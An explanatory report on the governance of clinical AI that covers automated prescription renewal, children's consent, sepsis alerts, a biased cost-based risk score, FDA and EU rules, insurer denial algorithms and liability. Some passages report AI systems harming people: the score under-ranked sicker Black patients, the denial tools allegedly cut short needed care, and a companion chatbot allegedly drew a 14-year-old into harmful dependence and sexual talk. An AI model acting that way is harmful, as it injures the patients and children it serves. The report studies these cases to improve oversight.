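Software can ask a woman who has used the same contraceptive pill for six years about side effects and new symptoms, but she may not know that her blood pressure has risen, which can make pills containing oestrogen dangerous. At an appointment, a nurse would measure it and might also learn that she has put up with low moods because she thought every pill caused them, that she hopes to become pregnant next year, or that her boyfriend is pressing her to stop taking the pill. A blood-pressure machine in a pharmacy could take the measurement, but she would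 still miss the conversation. Michelle Mello's concern about losing preventive care, which Stanford Health Policy reports, applies more to the missed measurement than to the missed conversation.

For antidepressants, the missing question may be whether to keep taking them. A man who has felt well for a year truthfully tells the software that the drug works and that he has no new symptoms, so it renews the prescription. He may dislike the drug's effect on his sex life but have accepted it long ago. Stopping the drug could end that effect but would risk another depression, and he faces a choice like the one about *q*. Another man with the same history might sensibly stay on the drug for life.

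Automatic renewal also has benefits that a study of clinical accuracy would miss. A woman in a small town may not want to discuss contraception with a doctor who knows her mother. A man who is ashamed of his depression may find a form easier than a waiting room. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of pills, which can lead to an unwanted pregnancy or, with many antidepressants, dizziness and anxiety from stopping suddenly. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* argues for cheap, easy access and quotes Doctronic's promise never to sell patients' data or train AI on it.

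The company itself makes that promise, and the privacy it offers is limited. The patient avoids a conversation with a local doctor but gives a distant company proof of identity and a record of the drug. Some patients, but not all, will gladly make that exchange.

Renewing a prescription does not have to depend on a check-up. A clinic that refuses to renew the pill until a woman comes in may get her blood pressure measured, or may leave her without contraception. Software could renew a low-risk drug immediately while offering an appointment and checking whether the patient still wants to take it. This would keep access easy, but people who feel fine tend to skip optional appointments, so some of the benefit of required visits would be lost. A required visit is easier to justify for drugs where a missed problem is dangerous.

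### Children who can partly decide

Adults' values are usually settled enough to guide a decision, but children are still developing both their values and the ability to apply them. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) divide young patients into those who cannot decide, those who can partly decide, and those who can decide much as adults do. Doctors and parents choose for the first group according to the child's best interests, while the third group's wishes usually prevail, even when they seem unwise.

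Most children are in the middle group. Their wishes should count for more as their understanding grows, and for less when a decision is complicated, dangerous or irreversible. The effect of overruling them matters too, so a single injection that a child resists is easier to justify than months of treatment under restraint.

The paper's main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old who has heart failure after treatment for leukaemia. She refuses a transplant, though she will probably die within months without it. The example is based on Hannah Jones, whose case made the news in Britain in 2008. Jones later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad.

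Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether software might help by predicting what a child will want as an adult. Such a prediction could not work as it does for S., who once had adult values that software might recover, because Hannah's adult values do not exist yet. They may also depend on the decision itself, since a girl who has the transplant may come to value the life it gave her, while one who refuses it may die before she can regret refusing. It is also unclear whether Hannah's views at 18 or at 40 should count. Wilkinson and colleagues give such predictions at most a supporting role in judging what is best for the child. Even that would require evidence that the predictions are accurate, which would take years of follow-up to collect.

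### What a teenager may keep from a parent

Parents have authority over a child's care because they usually know the child and want what is best. But a 15-year-old who expects her parents to find out may not ask for contraception, or may hide an infection until it does lasting damage. Courts and lawmakers have had to decide when such a patient can get help without her parents.

In England's leading case, Victoria Gillick, a mother, challenged official guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her, holding that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. This standard is now known as Gillick competence. For contraception, the doctor should also try to persuade her to tell her parents,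 and consider whether she is likely to have sex anyway, whether her health would suffer without treatment, and whether treatment is in her best interests.

The test of capacity applies to one decision at a time. A 14-year-old may be able to consent to treatment for a minor infection but not to refuse a transplant. Refusal is also treated differently from consent. Wilkinson and colleagues note that courts have sometimes overridden a young person's refusal of life-saving treatment even when that person had the capacity to decide.

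American states mostly list the situations in which a minor can consent to care alone. Parents normally have to consent, but every state lets at least some minors consent to testing and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. The rules on contraception and mental-health care vary much more. Some states also allow a doctor to inform the parents of a minor who lawfully consented alone. A girl may therefore have a right to confidential care in one state but not in another.

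Chatbot companies have no comparable rule to follow when the same girl asks about contraception. The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, and generally does not cover a chatbot she uses on her own. The new chatbot laws mostly set fixed ages and specify when parents must be told about an emergency. Their requirements do not depend on whether a particular 15-year-old understands a particular decision.

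A chatbot would be poorly suited to applying the Gillick test. It may not know the girl's age, and it cannot tell whether she understands an explanation or whether an older boyfriend is typing her answers. But it can explain how emergency contraception works, how soon she must take it and which local clinics will see her in private, all without judging her competence. A library book can give her most of the same information. The nurse at the clinic can then see her alone, find out whether anybody is pressuring her, and decide whether she can consent.

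## How errors are found and corrected after release

A flawed algorithm repeats the same error in every similar case at every clinic that uses it, and doctors and patients may not notice for years. When a nurse misjudges a teenager's situation, the mistake affects one patient, and a colleague may notice it.

### Why flaws stay hidden

If software gave dangerous advice to one patient in 10,000, a hospital that used it for 5,000 patients a year would see about one such case every two years. Its doctors would probably blame bad luck or an unusual illness. Across 200 such hospitals, the flaw would affect 100 patients a year, but nobody would see the pattern without putting the cases together.

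Common errors can also go unnoticed, because each one looks like an ordinary event. When an alert fails to go off, the nurse's screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient. A patient left off a list for extra help because of a wrong risk score probably doesn't know the list exists. The harm may also appear late. Another hospital may find a missed tumour two years later, after the first hospital has replaced the software.

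Finding such flaws requires comparing the software's output with what later happened to many people, including those it did not flag. Researchers did this in two well-known American cases.

### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although few independent researchers had tested it.

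In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a test of a score meant to predict sepsis. They used the records of 38,455 stays at their university's hospital to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then checked whether the score had reached the alert level beforehand.

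| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the 843 patients it identified. Only 183 of them were treated late, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

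Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before relying on it, but a hospital can't tune an alert well without the kind of test that Wong's group carried out. One problem was that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In 2022, Epic released a second version that relied less on such orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records.

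The new version does better. A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and Wong's group measured 0.63 for the original version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, reports 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version. Its performance still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

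The way researchers evaluate a model can also hide its faults. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined 31,951 hospital stays. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, the second version's AUC was 0.86. When they counted every score separately, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. Nurses have to act on the current score without knowing how high it will later go, so the lower figures are probably closer to what they experience.

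### A score that measured spending instead of illness

Many American health systems give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Software chooses candidates by predicting who will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). According to SCAN Health Plan's presentation on the research, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the product reaches 70 million American patients a year.

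The researchers had the scores and medical records of patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more uncontrolled illness. Of the patients the software marked for extra help, 17.7% were Black. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the figure would have been 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input. Its designers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. In effect:

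cost = illness × share of the needed care that the patient receives

Two women may have illnesses that would each cost $10,000 a year to treat fully. One gets all the care she needs. The other cannot easily leave work or reach a clinic, so she gets 70% of it, at a cost of $7,000. The software correctly predicts both amounts and so ranks the second woman lower, although she is just as ill. In the United States, Black patients more often face such barriers to care.

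Obermeyer's team found the fault by checking the software's scores against patients' health. Testing the software only against its own target, cost, would have revealed nothing wrong, because its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. The team told the manufacturer, which reproduced the result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the company then worked together to change the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

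That is an unusually easy repair, and other companies can look for the same mistake in any product that uses a convenient number as a stand-in for what they care about. But a new formula only helps from then on, so somebody would have to rescore the patients the old one had missed.

### Which products a regulator checks first

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, and software can count as a device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and the statute itself set out, exempt software must meet four conditions:

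1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Exempt products do not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after they go on sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

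The agency relaxed its enforcement of the third condition in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer doctors a list of options to qualify. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the complaint that developers had to invent alternatives even where guidelines pointed to one treatment. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not changed its interpretation of the law, so it could presumably start enforcing again.

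Dropping the list may do little harm, since ranked lists misled radiologists more than single answers did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The fourth condition is a bigger weakness because it assumes that doctors who can check a recommendation will do so, and in several trials many doctors accepted bad advice.

It is unclear whether a sepsis alert now counts as a medical device. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) notes that the FDA no longer lists "time-critical" decisions as a reason to treat software as a device. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that, in the agency's examples, software that estimates long-term heart risk can be exempt, while software that predicts an imminent event still cannot.

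The FDA has so far only asked questions about how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no policy, and took comments until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper discusses evaluating such systems much as hospitals check a doctor's credentials, and ranking their risk by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Its example of the most independent kind is a system that prescribes medicine without a doctor. That puts Utah's trials at the top of the agency's scale of autonomy, though the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in them.

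The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could be sensible for software that has too many possible conversations to test in advance, but the monitoring would have to find errors that doctors and patients don't notice.

Under the American Medical Association's October framework for agentic AI, clinics should establish what the software does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable, according to Kallur. A clinic that followed the framework might well have tested the sepsis alert. But the framework is not binding, and a small clinic may lack both the patient numbers and the statisticians for such a test. The AMA has also called on the FDA to match its oversight of generative AI to the risk.

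The European Union exempts less software from review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products. This applies even when a doctor can check the software's advice, though some older products have until the end of 2028 to comply. The EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to August 2028.

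Neither system requires a comparable review of the general chatbots that children use. A company that doesn't present its chatbot as a medical product can usually stay outside the device rules, even if a 13-year-old asks it about her heartbeat or her wish to die. TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots* reports that the American Medical Association asked Congress to require companies to monitor the safety of all health chatbots continuously. Even California's Adam's Law leaves the pre-release assessment to the company.

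### How much an appeal can correct

Patients can sometimes get a decision corrected by appealing. The largest test of this is in American health insurance, where doctors must often ask the insurer for approval before treatment (prior authorization). Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the traditional public insurance for older people, have used algorithms to help decide these requests.

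The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient should need after leaving hospital by comparing them with records of about six million other patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

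His estate and other patients' families sued in November 2023. They allege that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. The newsletter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, with staff facing discipline if they missed it. If staff followed that target, their review added almost nothing to the algorithm's prediction. UnitedHealth has said that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

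In February 2025 the judge let the families' claims for breach of contract proceed. According to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), the court ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the requested financial data. The families are now trying to make the case a class action. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar suit.

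In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined how 19 insurers handled requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate for naviHealth's appealed denials was 97%. The data do not show which denials an algorithm influenced, and they cover admission, whereas Lokken's insurer ended care that had already begun.

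Across all services the pattern was similar. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of all denials that ended in a reversal was therefore:

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3%

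Of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 115 and won 93, and the other 885 stood unchallenged. Nobody knows how many of the 885 were wrong. The table shows three possibilities, treating every successful appeal as a wrong denial and every failed one as a right denial:

| Unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 270 | 34% |
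| 50% | 535 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 807 | 11.5% |

In the last row, unchallenged denials are wrong as often as challenged ones, so the share of wrong denials that appeals correct equals the share of all denials that people appeal. A higher success rate would not change that. Making appeals easier would help much more than making them fairer. If twice as many people appealed and won as often, about 186 in every 1,000 denials would be reversed. If the number of appeals stayed the same and the insurer granted them all, only 115 would be.

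A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, since a doctor may win by sending a test result that was missing from the original request. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal, so the last row may be too pessimistic. Success rates vary by type of care. The American Hospital Association (AHA) gives 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

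An insurer or regulator could estimate quite cheaply what share of unappealed denials were wrong. If independent doctors reviewed 400 of them chosen at random, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare used to require advance approval for very few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR that requires approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies review the requests and may use AI. Each company earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*).

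Medicare added three safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, companies lose money for poor quality, and a company forfeits its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But KFF reports that people appealed only 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare in 2022. At that rate, a company would forfeit its payment on only about one denial in 16, even if every appeal succeeded. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics also doubt the human review because of automation bias.

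Many of the early problems were administrative. In letters from the first three months, Medicare's managers questioned four of the six companies about delays, missing letters or patterns of denial. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had promised an initial decision within three. The company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The public learned of these letters because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that an earlier batch of records includes reports of harm to patients, but Hanson notes that the letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care.

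The pilot has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country, in which spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% in the first half of the year. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, so the fall could be a success or a large number of errors. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without treatment and see how many ended up in more pain or in an emergency room.

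WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end it, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled. The temporary law that funds WISeR expires on 11 December 2026, which gives Congress another chance to stop it. Some House members also want to bar AI from deciding that a treatment is not medically necessary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

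### Making correction routine

Outsiders exposed most of these problems, and they needed a hospital's records, a federal inspector's powers or a lawsuit to do it. Regulators and hospitals could make such checks routine, though no single method would catch every kind of error.

Incident reports work best for errors that people can see, such as a tenfold overdose. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. European law generally gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 after a death. The device rules place no equivalent duty on makers of exempt decision support software or general chatbots. Extending the duty to these makers would help, but incident reports would probably not have exposed the bias that Obermeyer's team found, because no doctor or patient saw anything go wrong.

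Finding flaws like that one requires audits by people who can see both the software's output and what happened to the patients. An auditor should check results separately for different groups, and against the outcome that matters, not only the one the designers chose. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA wants audits of clinical review tools every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or medical guidelines.

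Public logs would let others look for patterns without waiting for the next audit. Medicare Advantage insurers already report total requests, denials and appeals, but the inspector general wants Medicare to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. If the log also recorded which algorithm advised on the case, researchers could see whether one tool's denials were often overturned on appeal. Results from Utah's monthly checks of a sample of renewals could be added to a similar log.

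Retesting matters because a product can change without its seller doing anything. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many companies build on a language model from another firm, which may update the model after the medical product goes on sale. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of repeating standard tests periodically, having clinicians review samples and watching for gradual decline.

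A small sample will miss a fairly serious decline in quality. If an update doubled the rate of bad answers from 1% to 2%, reviewers would need to check about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They could avoid much of that work by giving both versions the same cases and reading only the answers that differ. A draft Senate bill would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, which could bring improvements to patients sooner. Including such a comparison in each review would make this safer.

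When a hospital finds a flaw in its software, it also has to find the patients affected. A drug company can trace a bad batch by its number. To trace a software error, a hospital must record which version handled each case, what information it received and what it recommended. If a version misread the doses on some labels between 4 March and 9 April, staff could then list every patient whose label it read in those weeks, check their prescriptions and call those at risk. Without such records, staff could repair the software but would have to wait for affected patients to complain.

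Reaching the people affected by an error is harder with children's chatbots. A company that discovered its chatbot had encouraged extreme dieting might want to contact every child who received the advice, but it could find them only if it had kept their conversations. Parents have good reason to object to a company storing years of their child's secrets. As a compromise, the company could keep the records for a few months, let only safety staff and auditors search them, and send any correction to the child's own account, since a message to the parents could reveal what the child had asked.

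## Who answers when a patient or a child is harmed

Fixing a flawed algorithm protects future patients but does not help those it has already harmed. In the United States, a patient harmed by a wrong recommendation will usually do better to sue the doctor who followed it, because a case against the software's maker is harder to prove. If no doctor approved the decision, or if a chatbot harmed a child, the maker may be the only one worth suing. American courts have only begun to decide what makers owe in those cases. The European Union's revised liability rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026.

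### One missed bleed and three possible defendants

Suppose a woman goes to hospital with a sudden, severe headache. Software wrongly marks her brain scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and she goes home with a bleed that leaves her disabled.

Her simplest claim is against the radiologist for malpractice. NSO's slide deck *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists what she must prove: that the radiologist owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury, and that the breach caused it. The breach is usually the hardest to prove. Her lawyers would call other radiologists to testify that a reasonably competent colleague would have seen the bleed. If the bleed was so faint that many would have missed it, she may lose.

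A radiologist is still accountable when the software makes a mistake. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that American malpractice law holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute divides the responsibility. But the standard of care can change, and if nearly all radiologists come to use such software, one who works without it may have to justify that choice in court.

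The woman could also sue the hospital. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the radiologist is an employee, the hospital may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying software it never tested or failing to train its staff. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that California's new laws make hospitals and clinics answer for clinical AI along with its developers.

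Her third possible defendant is the maker. In most of the United States, a product can be defective because the maker assembled it badly, designed it unsafely or gave inadequate warnings. For a design claim, she would often have to show that a safer design was practical, which means paying experts to study a model that even its engineers may not fully understand. She would also have to persuade the court that software is a product, since many courts have treated it as a service or as information.

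The radiologist's involvement also helps protect the maker from liability. Most states let the maker of a drug or medical device meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that followed software screening for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

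Federal approval can also protect a device's maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through lighter reviews, which generally leave patients free to sue.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules the software

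Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how AI affects blame in a 2025 NEJM AI study, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In the experiment, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's role varied. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

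| What the software did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 56% | 65% |
| Also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| Found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse to participants when the AI got the answer right, and had little or no protection when it made the same mistake. AJMC reports that participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. That is sensible, because a radiologist may have had good reason to dismiss an alarm if half of the system's alarms are false.

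The participants read a short description online. Real jurors hear from rival experts and argue with each other, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. But if doctors expect jurors to think this way, they have a reason to act on alarms they believe are false. Patients would then have more unnecessary scans and biopsies, and doctors would correct fewer of the software's mistakes.

A later experiment in Nature Health suggests a partial remedy. Participants judged a radiologist more favourably if the radiologist had read the scan once without AI and again with it, according to AJMC. But a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy such software to save time.

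### Whether doctors take the blame for software they cannot check

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the doctor to a heat sink, a piece of metal that draws heat away from a computer chip. The doctor absorbs liability for an AI system's mistakes without having designed it, chosen it or seen how it reached its answer. A doctor may not know, for example, that a program recommending diabetes treatment is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

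They see a warning in self-driving cars. In many Tesla crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. That is too late for a driver to do anything, yet under British law the driver would probably still be liable. A doctor with one minute to approve each of the software's decisions has a similar problem.

Their paper concerns British law, but the incentives it describes are much the same in the United States. A patient needs less evidence to prove a doctor's negligence than to win a case against a software company, and the hospital can pay the damages. The doctor could then ask the company to contribute, but would have to prove that the company was also liable, and the contract may rule out such a claim. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) complains that some companies still "disclaim everything", as they did when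 their software only scheduled appointments, even though it may now write a suicide risk assessment.

Lawton and colleagues predict that some doctors will respond by switching the software off. Their patients will be worse off if the software is good. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at the hospitals in Bradford, England, declared an interest as "a potential liability sink".

There is a good case for keeping one named person responsible. If a doctor, a hospital, a software company and the supplier of its language model share the blame equally, each may rely on the others to be careful. A doctor who will have to explain the decision has a reason to check it, and can notice when the patient doesn't match the record. Holding one person responsible also saves an injured patient from having to sue four parties who blame one another.

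This argument assumes that the doctor can act on the motive. In the Chinese experiment by Liu and Wu, telling doctors that they were fully responsible did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The threat of a lawsuit may work better than a statement in an experiment, but it cannot help a radiologist find an error that the available information does not reveal.

Lawton and colleagues would change the software as well as the law. In the diabetes example, the software could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack, and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. The doctor would again be making a decision instead of approving one, so it would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible for it. The software's maker would be responsible for wrong predictions. This approach would work much better for choosing between treatments than for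 reading a brain scan, where the prediction is the diagnosis.

### The AMA's framework and its rivals

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework that gives doctors, developers and health organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the association argues that doctors should not have to act as the safeguard between the software and the patient when much of its development and use is beyond their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also criticises indemnification clauses, in which a software company's customers promise to cover its legal costs.

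The principle behind it appeared two weeks earlier in the association's guidance on agentic AI. Kallur reports that clinics should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent harm. For the missed bleed, that would mean asking who knew the software had trouble with faint bleeds. If the maker knew and told nobody, it would bear most of the responsibility. If it told the hospital but the hospital didn't tell its radiologists, much of the responsibility would shift to the hospital.

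In November the AMA turned these ideas into demands for new laws:

- Doctors who use an AI product as intended would be protected from liability if it injures a patient.
- Doctors would also have protection when they decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice.
- Makers and sellers would be liable for defective products, and would have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.
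- Hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible if it causes harmful errors.

The second demand would help correct the incentive that the juror experiment revealed. The first is harder to defend, because a radiologist can use software exactly as its maker intended and still carelessly miss an obvious bleed. If "as intended" covered that radiologist, the law would give the person closest to the patient less reason to be careful. The AMA insists elsewhere that doctors keep authority over medical decisions, and its own principle is that accountability should follow authority.

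Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline American doctors, would make the physician solely liable for harm from medical AI tools. He said the AMA believed in shared liability. Licensing boards can discipline doctors but not software companies, which may partly explain the difference. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) reports that the two organisations have since held a joint forum and published its proceedings on 12 November 2026.

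Other groups favour rules that would put most of the burden on someone else. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals cannot see inside them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to generative AI and not to impose monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

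A proposal in *AI liability*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, would also divide responsibility among developers, health systems and clinicians, but would require a human to make every final decision about diagnosis and treatment. That requirement would rule out the later phases of Utah's trials. The article also cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in its European region had standards for who is liable when AI makes a mistake.

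### When no doctor approved the decision

Suppose Utah's prescription trial has reached its final phase, and Doctronic's software renews a blood thinner for a man who had a bleeding ulcer last month. The pharmacy network's records don't mention the ulcer, the software's questions don't reveal it, and he bleeds again. Because no doctor reviewed the request, none can have been careless in approving it.

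Doctronic has malpractice insurance, which could compensate the man. But as Michelle Mello pointed out, Doctronic's terms also disclaim liability. Liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If a court enforced the disclaimer, Doctronic might owe him nothing, and the insurer would then have nothing to pay.

A court might well refuse to enforce the disclaimer. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court threw out a release that a hospital had made a patient sign, reasoning that people who need treatment are in no position to bargain. Courts in other states have taken a similar view of medical care, but the rules vary. A company could also argue that an optional $4 renewal is not much like admission to a hospital. Even a disclaimer that would fail in court may discourage an injured patient from calling a lawyer.

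Utah's agreement limits the penalties the state will impose but does not specify how much an injured patient can recover. A regulator could close the gap by requiring the company to drop the disclaimer as a condition of the trial.

A court would also need a standard for judging the software. Lawton and colleagues ask whether it should be that of a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. A careful doctor with the man's full record would have seen the ulcer, so the renewal was probably negligent by the first standard, but a reasonable AI with access only to pharmacy records might have approved it. Lawton and colleagues point out that a company asking for the lower standard would be admitting that its software gives worse care than a doctor.

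Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the injury.

### What the Garcia ruling allowed

Chatbots that talk to children usually operate without a doctor or malpractice insurance. The most important American ruling on these products is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company had released a dangerous product to children and that its characters had drawn him into a harmful dependence and sexual conversations.

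The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, just as it protects films and video games. Courts had rejected earlier lawsuits that blamed songs for suicides. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive speech.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case proceed. She held that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights but had not explained why words that a language model strings together count as speech. Nobody at the company chose the replies that Setzer received in the way a novelist chooses words to express something. Conway wrote that the court was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, so the company could make the argument again with more evidence.

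The company also argued that its app was a service, not a product. American product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas, so a reader cannot bring a product liability claim against a publisher over a book's defective contents. Conway allowed Garcia to bring product claims over the app's design, including the alleged lack of an adequate age check, but not over ideas or expression as such.

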